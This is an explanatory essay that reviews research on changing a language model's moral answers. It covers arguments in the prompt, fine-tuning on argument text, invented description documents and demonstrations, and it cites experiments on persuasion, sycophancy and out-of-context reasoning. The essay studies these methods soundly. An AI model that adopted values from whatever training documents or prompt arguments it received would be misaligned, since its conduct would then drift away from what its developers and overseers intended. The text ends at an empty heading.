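# Persuading a Language Model in the Prompt or Training It on the Same Arguments: Two Routes to Changing Its Values

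## What are the two routes, and what would count as a change of values?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. It writes answers, essays and code by repeatedly picking a piece and adding it to the text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them moral questions as well as practical ones. People can try to change the answers in two main ways. They can put an argument in the prompt and ask again, or they can train the model on the argument, or on text about it, and then ask with nothing added to the prompt. Most of the research on either route concerns matters of fact or the conduct of AI assistants, so it helps to define a change of values early and distinguish it from things that resemble it.

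### Prompts, weights and training

The prompt is the text a model receives before it answers. It includes the user's question, any attached documents, the earlier turns of the conversation, and usually a system prompt, which holds standing instructions from the company running the product. The context window is the most text the model can take in at once. In-context persuasion means trying to change a model's answers or choices by putting arguments in the prompt.

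Everything else the model brings to a question is in its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, describes a weight as the strength of a connection between two nodes in the model's network. Training adjusts these numbers to reduce the model's mistakes, and they then stay fixed while people use the model. In pretraining, the first stage, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months to produce a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the base model for a use such as answering questions as an assistant. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of texts.

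### One argument in four forms

The running example will be Jeremy Bentham's argument about animals, which appears in a footnote to *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, a book he had privately printed in 1780 and published in 1789. Bentham observed that the French had already recognized that black skin is no reason to abandon a human being to a tormentor. He wrote that people might one day see that the number of a creature's legs, or the hairiness of its skin, is just as poor a reason. He argued that reason and speech cannot draw the line either, since a grown horse or dog has more of both than a month-old infant. Even if it had less, he thought, the question that matters would still be "Can they suffer?" 1000-Word Philosophy's *Can They Suffer?* (2022) restates the conclusion as a choice between accepting that all who can suffer deserve equal consideration of their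 suffering and naming a difference between all humans and all other animals that makes it acceptable to inflict suffering on one group only.

The argument combines a factual premise, that a hen can feel pain, with a moral one, that a trait with no bearing on pain cannot excuse causing it. The conclusion is about suffering, so it is a more direct objection to battery cages than to eating eggs.

A model can meet this argument, or its conclusion, in four forms.

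| Form | What it might look like | When the model meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Argument text in the prompt | Bentham's footnote, followed by a question about buying eggs from caged hens | While answering, with its weights unchanged |
| Argument text as training data | The same footnote, with no question attached | During fine-tuning, before any question |
| Description documents | An invented news article reporting that a certain assistant gives weight to animal suffering when it plans meals | During fine-tuning |
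| Demonstrations | A request for a canteen order, with a reply in which the assistant leaves out the caged eggs and states the extra cost | During fine-tuning |

Argument text gives reasons without mentioning an AI, whereas a description document mentions an AI and may give no reasons. A demonstration shows the desired behavior and can leave out both the argument and the label. These types can be combined, as in a demonstration where the assistant gives Bentham's reasons before it acts.

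The form of the training text can matter even when its sentences stay the same. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained models on short reactions to everyday events, each written from a single belief about the self, such as being incapable. They then gave the models a questionnaire covering kinds of thought absent from the training data, and measured how much more often the models chose the reply expressing the trained belief. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the share rose by 22.0 percentage points when the sentences had appeared as the model's own replies, 16.5 when they had appeared as another person's thoughts, 13.8 as entries in a thought record, and 11.2 as examples on a therapy worksheet. The order was the same in two other models. Ease of learning does not explain it, since one of those two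 models learned the worksheet version best and generalized from it least. Beliefs about the self are not moral views, and the four presentations differed in layout as well as in whose thoughts they contained. Still, the result is a good reason to specify the form of the text when describing a model as "trained on Bentham".

### The two effects, defined

Write x for a question, y for an answer, c for a text such as Bentham's footnote, and θ for the model's weights. The expression p(y | x; θ) is the probability that a model with those weights gives answer y to question x. Then:

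- the **context effect** is the difference between p(y | x, c; θ) and p(y | x; θ);
- the **training effect** is the difference between p(y | x; θ′) and p(y | x; θ), where θ′ are the weights after training.

Suppose a model answers yes in 40 of 100 trials when asked whether a canteen should stop buying caged eggs. It answers yes 70 times when the footnote is in the prompt. A copy fine-tuned on the footnote answers yes 55 times without the footnote in the prompt. The context effect would be 30 percentage points, and the training effect would be 15.

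Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, write the context effect in nearly this way, as a move from p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c), where ∅ is an empty context. They also give a version that replaces the answer y with an action a. In their example, which also suits Bentham, supporting veganism is an answer and choosing a vegan restaurant is an action. The same substitution works for the training effect.

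By these definitions, if someone deletes c, the model returns to exactly p(y | x; θ), because nothing else has changed. A context effect therefore lasts only while the text stays in the window or a memory feature keeps putting it back. Deleting the text after training does not undo the training effect, because the model uses the new weights for every later question, including questions that nobody meant to affect.

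Neither difference alone isolates the effect of the argument, because fine-tuning on almost anything shifts some answers. When Wu and colleagues trained models on emotionally neutral replies, the models chose the reply expressing the belief of being worthy 13.9 to 24.4 points more often than before. Without this neutral comparison, that rise would have looked like an effect of the belief training. A study of Bentham's footnote would need a similar control for each route, with an unrelated passage of similar length in the prompt for one and a model fine-tuned on unrelated text for the other.

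### Belief, stated view, value, compliance

Four things can lie behind the answer "yes, stop buying caged eggs", and they are easy to run together.

A *factual belief* is about how things are, for example that hens in cages suffer. A *stated moral view* is the moral judgment a model gives when asked. A *value that guides choices* shows in what the model does when nobody has raised the subject and when acting on the value means giving something up. *In-context compliance* is answering in line with a text in the prompt without believing its claim or adopting its value.

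*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses words such as "belief", "value" and "preference" as operational descriptions of measured behaviour and internal representations, and it makes sense to use them that way here too. We can ask whether a model stops putting caged eggs on its shopping list without deciding whether it has convictions.

Tests of models' views on animals already distinguish some of these. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, gave 17 models 1,003 statements that took the use of animals for granted, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist, meaning that they discriminate by species, but judged only 34% morally wrong. They judged 28% of the statements about meat morally wrong. So the models could recognize speciesism but mostly did not condemn it. Teaching a model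 to recognize speciesism better would improve its knowledge without changing its stated moral view.

A model that has read or been trained on Bentham might condemn factory farming whenever someone asks, yet plan a week of meals exactly as it did before. Its stated view has changed, but the meal plan alone doesn't show whether its values have. The model may have learned only which verdict goes with the words "factory farming". Or it may now give animal suffering some weight, but give more to the user's evident wishes.

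The nearest real test has this problem. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models book outings for users who expressed enthusiasm and did not mention animals. Booking at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time. The best model avoided it 64.7% of the time, and the two worst 19%. The researchers had deliberately made the harmful option the closest match to each request, such as a bullfight for a user who wants an authentic Seville spectacle, so a low score could reflect indifference to animals, attention to the customer's request, or both. When the system prompt described a travel company that favours outings good for people, animals and places, the rate rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers suggest that the models already had a dormant concern for animals, but they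 acknowledge that newer models may simply be better at following any added framing.

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) uses a cleaner design, a farming game that names the animal and usually makes the model spend a little fuel to spare it. Each of nine models drove tractors, and when an animal blocked the way, the model could swerve or drive over it without penalty. The models hardly ever hit rocks, which damaged the tractor, so poor steering does not explain the animal deaths. When the briefing said that the crew's morality would also count, without defining morality, five of the six reasoning models killed fewer than 6% of the animals. When that statement was removed, all six killed more than 84%. Adding four bullet points about how the tractor works after the morality instruction raised one model's kill rate from 3% to 18% and another's from 4% to 39%, while filler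 of the same length made no difference. One model that spared nearly every animal also spared the hay bales, so its low kill rate is weak evidence that it valued animals. By the definition above, most of these models did not have a value that guided their choices unprompted, only a disposition that depended on what the prompt said.

The menu planner has a new stated view, but nothing yet supports the stronger claim. A further test would offer it two menus that suit the user equally well, then two where the kinder one costs slightly more. Work on other moral topics suggests it would be unsurprising if the model didn't choose the kinder menus. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, found mismatches between the values models state and the dialogue they then write, even when the models reasoned explicitly first. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey,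 concludes that the gap between moral judgment and conduct widens sharply when models act as autonomous agents.

**The abolitionist.** In the other case, a system prompt instructs the model to play a campaigner for abolishing all animal farming. Asked about eggs, the model denounces the trade with conviction. Nobody would call this a change of mind. The context effect is still large, perhaps larger than the footnote would produce, because the formula measures only how far the answers moved and not the reason they moved.

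What happens inside models in such roles has been the subject of one direct study, on facts. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models speak as historical figures who held beliefs now known to be false, such as Darwin on the luminiferous aether. They read the models' internal activity with truth probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to tell true statements from false ones. A prompt was enough to make the larger model take on the identity in every check, with little change in what the probes registered as true. Fine-tuning the model on 300 in-character answers per figure did not do much more. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, the figures' false beliefs rose by 0.05. So compliance has a counterpart on the training route, and a model can learn a part from its training data as well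 as from its prompt. (Deeper kinds of character training moved the probes further.)

Models role-play values imperfectly. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), they were less accurate at picking the action that fitted a named value when told to impersonate someone who held that value than when simply told to pick the fitting action.

A model given Bentham's footnote in a prompt may only be complying, like a model asked to play the campaigner. A user who pastes the footnote in and then asks about eggs has hinted at the answer they want. Researchers call the tendency to agree with a user's views sycophancy, and usually treat it as a defect separate from being persuaded. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), which traced how eight models revised their own moral judgments under disagreement, argues instead that sycophancy is the visible part of a broader mechanism for updating beliefs. If that is right, there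 is no sharp line between compliance and persuasion, though clear cases can still be told apart. A model playing the campaigner should drop the campaigner's views when the user ends the role-play mid-conversation, while a persuaded model should keep its new views.

### Three tests

*Generalization* is how far a change reaches beyond the text that caused it. Bentham wrote about horses and dogs, but a model that has accepted his argument should also treat transporting live fish or choosing a mousetrap as raising a question about suffering. In the farming game, all nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. Bentham's argument doesn't support that distinction, and the game's designers suspect that the models were protecting the farmer's property. A change can also reach too far. Wu and colleagues trained models on reactions that follow from believing oneself incapable.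 These models were about three to six times as likely as those trained on reactions from the opposite belief to reply "I don't know" to factual questions they had previously answered correctly.

*Persistence* is whether a change remains after the prompt is removed, or after later training on other material. A change that depends only on the prompt disappears with it by definition, so it is more useful to measure how well the change lasts as the conversation continues. For a change made by training, the open question is whether the next round of fine-tuning erodes it.

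*Likeness to human change of mind* covers both what changes a model's views and what else changes with them. Wu and colleagues took their predictions from Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy, in which one belief about the self organizes how a person reacts, copes and explains events. After training on immediate reactions alone, all ten of their models shifted towards the trained belief at every other level of the questionnaire. This pattern of results is humanlike, but the process that produced it may or may not resemble anything in a patient. A humanlike change is also not necessarily a better one, because people often resist good arguments.

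### Why evidence about facts may not carry over

Much of the best evidence on what training can implant comes from studies of false facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured how deeply models believed such facts by checking whether the models used them in other tasks, whether they kept believing them when challenged, and how they represented them internally. The researchers note that normative beliefs were among the things they did not test. That limit matters for several reasons.

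A model uses its factual beliefs as inputs to a task. If it believes cakes bake at 450 °F, it will write that figure into the code for a smart oven, since nothing in the task conflicts with it. A value, however, has to compete with the user's request, the price and the instructions of whoever runs the product. The farming game gives an idea of how easily these can outweigh it.

Truth probes are also harder to interpret here, because researchers build them from statements whose truth nobody disputes, and people do dispute "it is wrong to cage hens". A probe that responded to that statement might be tracking how common the opinion is.

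Experiments with implanted facts usually give the model a belief it did not hold before, often one that contradicts its earlier training. Bentham's footnote, by contrast, is famous and freely available, so a large model has very probably seen it many times in pretraining. If the model still calls most meat-eating acceptable, that is unlikely to be because it doesn't know the argument, and showing it the argument again may have a quite different effect from supplying a missing fact.

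Post-training may matter more for values as well. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) reports that the models it examines develop broad moral comprehension during pretraining, while the decision to refuse a request is a thin control added afterwards that draws on only a narrow part of that comprehension. If so, documents about animal suffering could add to what a model understands but barely change what it does.

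Evidence about how models learn facts partly applies to values too. Bentham's argument has a factual premise, so a model newly convinced that fish feel pain may change its verdict on trawling without changing its values. Description documents also make factual claims. If an article reports that an assistant gives weight to animal suffering, research on implanted facts bears directly on whether a model trained on the article will accept that claim. Whether the model then starts to behave like the assistant is a separate question about conduct.

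## What happens to a model's answers when it reads a moral argument in its prompt?

A language model often changes its answer to a moral question after reading an argument about it, especially when the question is a close call. How often this happens varies widely between models and with how the question is asked. A changed answer is only weak evidence that the argument persuaded the model. Geng and colleagues ran one of the broadest experiments on this.

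### Arguing, reading and asking again

In the experiment, a model first answered a question with nothing else in the prompt. It then did a task whose text stayed in the context window, and answered the same question again. The main results are the share of answers that switched sides on a two-way choice.

In two of the tasks, another model tried to change a model's answer. In a debate, two models with opposing answers argued. In one-sided persuasion, one model spent ten rounds trying to persuade another with an assigned technique: facts, appeals to values, social norms, empathy, or endorsements from admired people. Both tasks used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries. Language models wrote the dilemmas from principles in Michael Sandel's book *Justice*. In one dilemma, street artists want to perform with loudspeakers and projectors before the city has processed their permits. The safety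 queries were requests that one model would answer and another would refuse.

The other two tasks had no persuasive aim. In the reading task, a model summarized up to 80,000 words of a political text. In the research task, it searched the web for material about the same text and took notes. Seven of the 14 texts were conservative and seven were progressive. Before and after each task, the model answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion.

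The researchers also measured actions. For the street artists, they told the model it was a city official, asked what it would decide, and had GPT-5-mini judge which side the reply favoured. For some political items, they gave the model software tools. For example, refusing entry to a traveller without documents at a simulated border checkpoint counted as support for stricter immigration controls.

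The table gives the percentage of stated views that changed, followed by the percentage of actions.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion by facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
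| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

(The paper's separate figures for each text put Grok 4's average for actions after reading at about 32%, not 23.3%.)

Facts changed GPT-5's stated views most often, and the other four techniques changed between 60.8% and 65.7% of them. Empathy changed the most of Claude Sonnet 4's stated views, at 29.3%, and endorsements changed the fewest, at 15.1%. The choice of technique made no detectable difference to either model's actions.

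During persuasion, the models' stated views moved in the early rounds and then levelled off, while their actions kept changing as the conversation went on. Longer extracts from conservative books generally produced larger shifts, up to the 80,000-token maximum (a token is a word or part of one). Progressive books produced a shift early or not at all. The models already leaned progressive, so they had less room to move in that direction.

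The debate and persuasion figures combine moral dilemmas with safety queries, so they don't give a rate for moral verdicts alone. Claude often refused the safety queries, and the researchers say this made it more likely to convince its opponent that a request was harmful. GPT-5 may therefore have shifted in some cases because it accepted Claude's warning. The action tests are also easier than the test proposed earlier for whether a model holds a value, since a model playing a city official gives up nothing by choosing either side.

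AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), an article by Jiayi Geng about the same experiments, opens by describing Grok 4 as "trained" on the conservative texts, but later makes clear that the models' weights did not change.

### How often would the answers have changed anyway?

A model's output is usually partly random, so its answer to the same question can change. Geng and colleagues do not report how often answers changed when they asked a question twice with no text in between. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell how much of a shift the text caused.

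The error can be large. Suppose a model answers yes with probability p every time, whatever else is in the prompt. Two independent answers will then differ with probability 2p(1 − p). The canteen model in the earlier example said yes 40 times in 100, so it would change its answer 48% of the time when asked again, even with no argument in the prompt. A model that said yes 90% of the time would change its answer 18% of the time. This rate is highest, at 50%, when p is one half.

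GPT-5's 72.7% is therefore too high for instability alone to explain, while its 54.7% is only just over the limit. Claude's 24.9% and 27.2% could in principle have occurred without any persuasion. Models are often more stable than this, but instability is more likely here because the researchers picked cases on which models disagreed and gave instructions to write dilemmas with no obviously correct answer.

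The significance tests for the political texts in *The malleable mind* don't settle whether the texts changed the models' stated views. They compare the share of changed answers with zero, but a share can't be negative, so ordinary instability would also push it above zero. The paper's better argument is that the shifts followed the politics of the text. Grok 4's results support this for conservative texts. After it read *Mandate for Leadership*, a conservative policy programme, 51.0% of its two-way choices changed, and its ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 moved an average of 56.3 points away from the side it had started on. After it read Marx's *Capital*, 27.5% of its choices changed, but its ratings moved by an average of −0.1 points. The change after *Mandate for Leadership* looks like a real change of stated view, while the change after *Capital* could be mostly instability.

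As a rough baseline, only 1.7% of GPT-5's stated political views changed after research, so its answers to those survey items must barely change on repetition, and most of the 13.5% change after reading is probably a real effect. Its actions, however, changed about as often after research (9.9%) as after reading (10.1%). Gemini's actions changed in 23% to 33% of cases whichever of the 14 texts it had read, which is roughly what we'd expect if repetition alone changed about a quarter of them.

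### A study with a baseline

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measures how often a model's moral verdict changes when the prompt stays the same. The researchers collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B to judge who was to blame. When they submitted each unaltered post three times, GPT-4.1's verdicts differed on 3.9% of posts and DeepSeek V3's on 13.4%.

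The researchers then had another model alter the posts and counted how often the verdict differed from the usual one. Trivial edits, such as a remark about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, and a brief persuasion cue changed 10.8%. Retelling the story from a different point of view, without the forum's own language, changed 24.3%, even though the conflict stayed the same.

The persuasion cues changed 12.1% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 10.6% of DeepSeek V3's. GPT-4.1's rate was three times its baseline, while DeepSeek's was below its own, so the similar rates don't mean that the two models were equally easy to persuade. The baseline allows generously for instability, because it counts any disagreement among three answers. DeepSeek may therefore still have responded to some cues, but its flip rate isn't enough to show that it did.

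When the narrator of a post added that most people thought they had overreacted, verdicts blaming the narrator, alone or along with others, rose by 4.3 percentage points. That could be reasonable, since other people's opinions are some evidence about a quarrel, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their cues mix new evidence with rhetoric. Narrators who defended themselves were blamed more. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which made her anxious. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question, three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming him.

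How the question was asked had a larger effect than the cues. Requiring an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Removing the instructions, so that the models just replied to the post, changed 55.0%, and the share of replies blaming only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. (Another model had to sort these free-form replies into verdicts, which adds some error.) Even models that reason at length before answering changed 19.4% of their verdicts across the altered formats and texts. A researcher who uses one question format before a model reads Bentham's footnote and another afterwards could easily mistake the effect of the format for the effect of the footnote.

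Unstable verdicts were also the easiest to change. Verdicts that blamed nobody or everybody flipped 2.7 times as often as verdicts that blamed one side. An earlier study, *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (Huang, Pi and Mougan, 2024), found a similar pattern with deliberate persuasion. One model chose between two actions in each of 100 ambiguous scenarios, a second model argued for the other action, and the first then chose again with the conversation in its prompt. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, the most persuadable of eight models, changed their choice in almost half the scenarios. When Llama 3.1 70B tried to persuade Claude 3 Haiku, the probability of choosing an action changed by an average of 0.49 in ambiguous scenarios and 0.06 in clear ones. Conversations of up to ten turns had only slightly more effect than shorter ones.

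Bentham's argument should shift a model's answers most on questions that were close calls before the model read it. For many models, that probably includes whether caged eggs are wrong, but not whether torturing a dog is wrong.

### Measuring movement towards an answer

Counting changed answers also misses cases where an argument makes a model much less sure of its answer without changing it. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with the targeted persuasion score, which measures how far a text moves a model's probabilities towards a chosen answer.

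To calculate it, the researcher first lists the possible answers and chooses a target. Suppose the question is how wrong it is to buy eggs from caged hens, on a scale from 0 to 9, and the target is 9. The researcher then sets a distance between each pair of answers. Here, the distance between answers a and b is |a − b| / 9, so a 6 is closer to the target than a 3. The Wasserstein distance, W, is the least total movement of probability needed to turn the model's actual probabilities into the target, counting both how much probability moves and how far. With a single target answer, W is the average distance from each answer to the target, weighted by the answer's probability.

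The researcher calculates this distance with and without the text in the prompt, and subtracts:

score = W(p(y | x; θ), t) − W(p(y | x, c; θ), t)

Here t is the target distribution, and the other symbols are defined as before. The score is positive if the text moved the model towards the target and negative if it moved the model away. The numbers below are invented.

| Text in the prompt | Probability of 3 | Probability of 6 | Probability of 9 | Distance to 9 | Score |
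|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | |
| Bentham's footnote | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| A milder leaflet | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.03 |

In the first row, the distance is 0.60 × 6/9 + 0.30 × 3/9, which is 0.50. The most likely answer is 3 in every row, so a researcher who recorded only that answer would conclude that neither text had any effect. A simpler version of the score treats every wrong answer as equally wrong, so it equals the rise in the probability of the target, which is the context effect defined earlier. On this version, the footnote scores 0.20 and the leaflet scores 0, although the leaflet moved some probability from 3 to 6.

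The score can show effects that don't appear in the printed answers. Nguyen and colleagues had Qwen-2.5 models rate films after reading nine good reviews and one bad one. The bad review lowered the score more when it came first or last than when it came in the middle, but the ratings the models would have printed did not show this. In another test, a model placed sentences from British party manifestos on a left–right scale. A long technical definition of the scale moved its scores towards the experts' ratings by an average of only 0.011 on social issues and 0.016 on economic ones, and the effect on individual sentences was inconsistent. Both tests illustrate the method, but neither involved moral judgments, so they don't show how much a moral argument would change the score.

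The score is calculated from the probabilities of the answers, so it doesn't depend on which answer the model happens to give on a single try. It requires a fixed list of answers and access to their probabilities, which a researcher working with a closed model may have to estimate by asking the same question many times. Like the context effect, the score doesn't show why the answer changed. The model may just be following an instruction, as in one of the researchers' examples, which tells it to pretend that Austria's official language is Tagalog.

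### Newer tests

Research from 2026 covers a wider range of models and texts, though much of it concerns added details and mood, not arguments. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) added details about consequences, emotions or relationships to moral dilemmas, and nearly all of their 22 models became more willing to break a moral rule. People in a comparison survey responded most to different details than the models did.

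Even morally irrelevant text can change a model's answers. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) tested emotionally charged passages that added no morally relevant facts. Compared with neutral text, negative passages made helpful or kind choices less likely, and positive ones made them more likely. Bentham's footnote mentions tormentors and abandoned victims, so its grim content might affect a model's answers separately from the footnote's argument.

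The models with detailed figures above date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors are not necessarily steadier. *The malleable mind* reports that more capable models often shifted more. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* found that, within a model family, larger models' answers to a moral questionnaire varied more between assigned characters. Huang and colleagues, however, found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility.

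### What might explain a shift?

Suppose a model condemns eggs from caged hens more often after reading Bentham. It may have followed his reasons, deferred to the user, imitated the voice of the text, or changed its answer by chance. These explanations can all be partly true, and testing each one requires a different control text.

| Explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
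| Unstable answers | No text, then an unrelated passage of the same length and mood | Answers change as often as after the footnote |
| Deference to the user | The user says that cages are wrong and gives no reasons; separately, the user supplies the footnote and rejects it | The bare opinion works as well as the footnote, and the footnote loses its effect once the user rejects it |
| Role-play | A passage by Bentham on another subject, such as prisons | The verdict on eggs changes anyway |
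| Persuasion by reasons | The footnote's conclusion, repeated to the same length without its reasons | The repeated conclusion has less effect than the footnote |

Deference is the best-studied rival explanation, but simple agreement with the user doesn't fit all the evidence. The man who defended himself over the tea presumably wanted support, and the models turned against him. In the debates, the opponent was another model rather than the user, although a model might defer to any insistent partner. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), an experiment on auditing, offers a way to separate the effects of deference and evidence. A partner, a peer, an external reviewer or the client's finance chief presses for a conclusion without adding any information about the case, and a separate control varies the content.

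*Beyond Sycophancy* draws on social psychology experiments in which people went along with a unanimous majority but resisted when a single ally dissented. As another check, a researcher could follow Bentham's footnote with one sentence from someone who disagrees and gives no reason. If that sentence cancelled the footnote's effect, the effect probably came from social pressure rather than Bentham's argument.

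Role-play is harder to rule out. Geng and colleagues deleted from each political book the sentences most closely related to the survey question. In this smaller test, the complete conservative texts changed 90.0% of Grok 4's answers, and so did the texts without their 200 most relevant sentences. The researchers concluded that a text's broader framing matters more than its information on the topic. However, the 200 sentences on their own also changed 90.0% of answers, so either part was enough. A framing effect also need not be role-play. Someone who accepts a book's general case for tradition might reasonably revise a view on a subject the book never mentions. The Bentham control has the same problem, because his writing on prisons could teach a model to weigh suffering.

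A result from Huang and colleagues suggests that a model can be easy to persuade with arguments but hard to influence by assigning it a role. They separately told models to answer a moral questionnaire as utilitarians, as followers of duty-based ethics or as virtue ethicists. Claude 3 Haiku, the easiest model to argue out of a decision, gave much the same answers under every instruction. One model on one questionnaire is thin evidence, but if models yielded to arguments only by adopting a suggested role, we'd expect Claude 3 Haiku's answers to change with its assigned role too.

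Testing whether an argument persuades a model requires a control text that asserts a view without arguing for it. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, by Hu, Luo and colleagues, uses an extreme version, repeating one assertion before a fixed question so that only the amount of repetition varies. If a model responds to reasons, Bentham's arguments should change its answers more than a page of "it is wrong to cage hens". The model should also respond more to good arguments than to bad ones, and defend its new view when someone challenges it.

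With those controls, a researcher could divide up the shift in the canteen example, where the footnote raised the number of yes answers from 40 to 70 in 100. If an equally grim passage on another subject raised it to 44, and the repeated conclusion raised it to 61, the reasons would account for about 9 of the 30 points. That subtraction assumes that the effects add together, which is less plausible when the answers are already close to 100% yes.

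## How can text a model was trained on shape what it does later?

If a model was fine-tuned on Bentham's footnote and someone later asks it about eggs, the footnote can affect the answer only through the model's weights. The question may not refer to Bentham at all. Researchers call it out-of-context reasoning when a model draws a conclusion or chooses an action using information it learned in training that is absent from the prompt. The early experiments on this gave invented chatbots odd habits. These habits are not values, but they make the steps easier to see than a moral question would.

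### The Pangolin test

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented seven chatbots for *Taken out of context*. Pangolin answered every question in German, Aardvark gave a country's international calling code, and Albatross answered incorrectly. The researchers fine-tuned models on statements about these chatbots, and checked by hand that none included examples of the chatbots answering questions. They then asked the models for Pangolin's reply to an English question, such as what the weather was like that day.

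To answer correctly, the model had to connect the name Pangolin with what it had learned about German, then write about the weather in German instead of just repeating that fact. In a harder version, the prompt left out the name and referred only to the AI assistant made by Latent, an invented company. The model then needed to know that Latent released Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German, two facts from separate training documents. The document about German shared no keywords with the prompt, and the model could not write out any intermediate steps.

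In the Pangolin test, the prompt doesn't contain an instruction to answer in German, and the training data doesn't contain the same question with a German answer. Since the model can't be following an instruction in the prompt or reproducing an answer from training, a German reply is hard to explain unless the model is using the description.

The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, on 300 identical copies of each description. Its accuracy across the seven tasks was at most 6%, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and they attributed the difference to noise in the grading. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, accuracy rose to 17%. Adding examples of other chatbots at work, without paraphrases, did not help. In the two-document version, the best model scored 9%, although with one wording of the prompt GPT-3 replied in German most of the time.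 The researchers did not determine why paraphrasing helps. It may help by presenting each fact in several orders, since models trained that A is B often fail to infer that B is A.

Models were much better at recalling a description than at acting on it. Even the smallest models could learn to state a chatbot's task when asked in a new way, but larger models had a clearer advantage in performing the task. The same gap could easily appear with values. A model might correctly say that an assistant gives weight to animal suffering, yet still order eggs from caged hens when playing that assistant.

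The percentages themselves are now mostly of historical interest. GPT-3 is far weaker than recent models at combining facts without writing out the steps.

### When descriptions and examples disagree

Nothing in the Pangolin training data conflicted with the description. But developers train a real assistant on many examples of how to reply, and these can conflict with a description of it. Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, don't show*, tested what happens when statements and examples conflict.

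Researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat, a small open model, on demonstrations in which the assistant gave advice about broken objects but refused to give advice about medical problems. Some versions of the training data also included statements about four body parts and four objects that did not appear in the demonstrations. These statements said that the assistant should give advice about two of the body parts and two of the objects, and refuse to give advice about the rest. A statement that the assistant should answer questions about hips would therefore conflict with the general pattern of refusing medical advice, but not with any single demonstration.

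The replies began with either "Sure" or "Sorry", so the researchers compared the probabilities of those two words:

effect = log(p(Sure) / p(Sorry)) with the statements − log(p(Sure) / p(Sorry)) without them

They reversed the sign where a statement prescribed a refusal. The average effect was 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.94. This multiplies the odds of the prescribed answer by about 1.8, which would raise a 1% chance of giving advice to just under 2%, though the paper gives 3%. The demonstrations still almost completely determined what the assistant did.

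In a second task, models wrote short profiles of teachers from different countries. In one version of the training profiles, 80% of the European teachers were men and 80% of the African teachers were women. The added statements claimed, for example, that almost all the teachers in a European country that did not appear in the profiles were women. The average effect ranged from 0.18 to 0.52 in four GPT-3 models and was 1.46 in Llama-2 7B. If the profiles alone led a model to describe a woman 20% of the time, the GPT-3 effects would raise that to between about 23% and 30%, and the Llama-2 effect would raise it to about 52%. A model that followed the statements completely would have reached roughly 90%.

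Meinke and Evans expected larger models to rely more on the statements, but the effect in GPT-3 rose only from 0.31 to 0.52 as the number of weights increased more than 400-fold.

A model could produce these results just by learning that "Italy" and "female" often appear together, without understanding the statements. To test this, the researchers removed the overlapping words. In one version, the statements named only cities, and the test named the country. In another, the statements used words such as "women" but never "female", the word the model had to produce. The effects usually shrank but mostly remained statistically significant. In Llama-2 7B, they were 0.45 and 1.06. So the models used at least some of the statements' meaning.

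This result suggests that a few hundred sentences about animal welfare probably won't outweigh an assistant's training to give customers what they ask for. But the statements had a measurable effect even where they conflicted with the overall pattern in the demonstrations.

Descriptions can also contradict each other, as accounts of a real assistant often do. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues attributed conflicting descriptions of chatbots to two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews. Other descriptions, with no source attached, agreed with TechNews 75% of the time. When they then asked GPT-3 about chatbots that appeared only in the conflicting reports, it gave the TechNews version in 92% of cases. The experiment tested recall rather than action, but it suggests that a model may give more weight to documents that agree with the rest of its training data.

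### Documents about how an AI behaves

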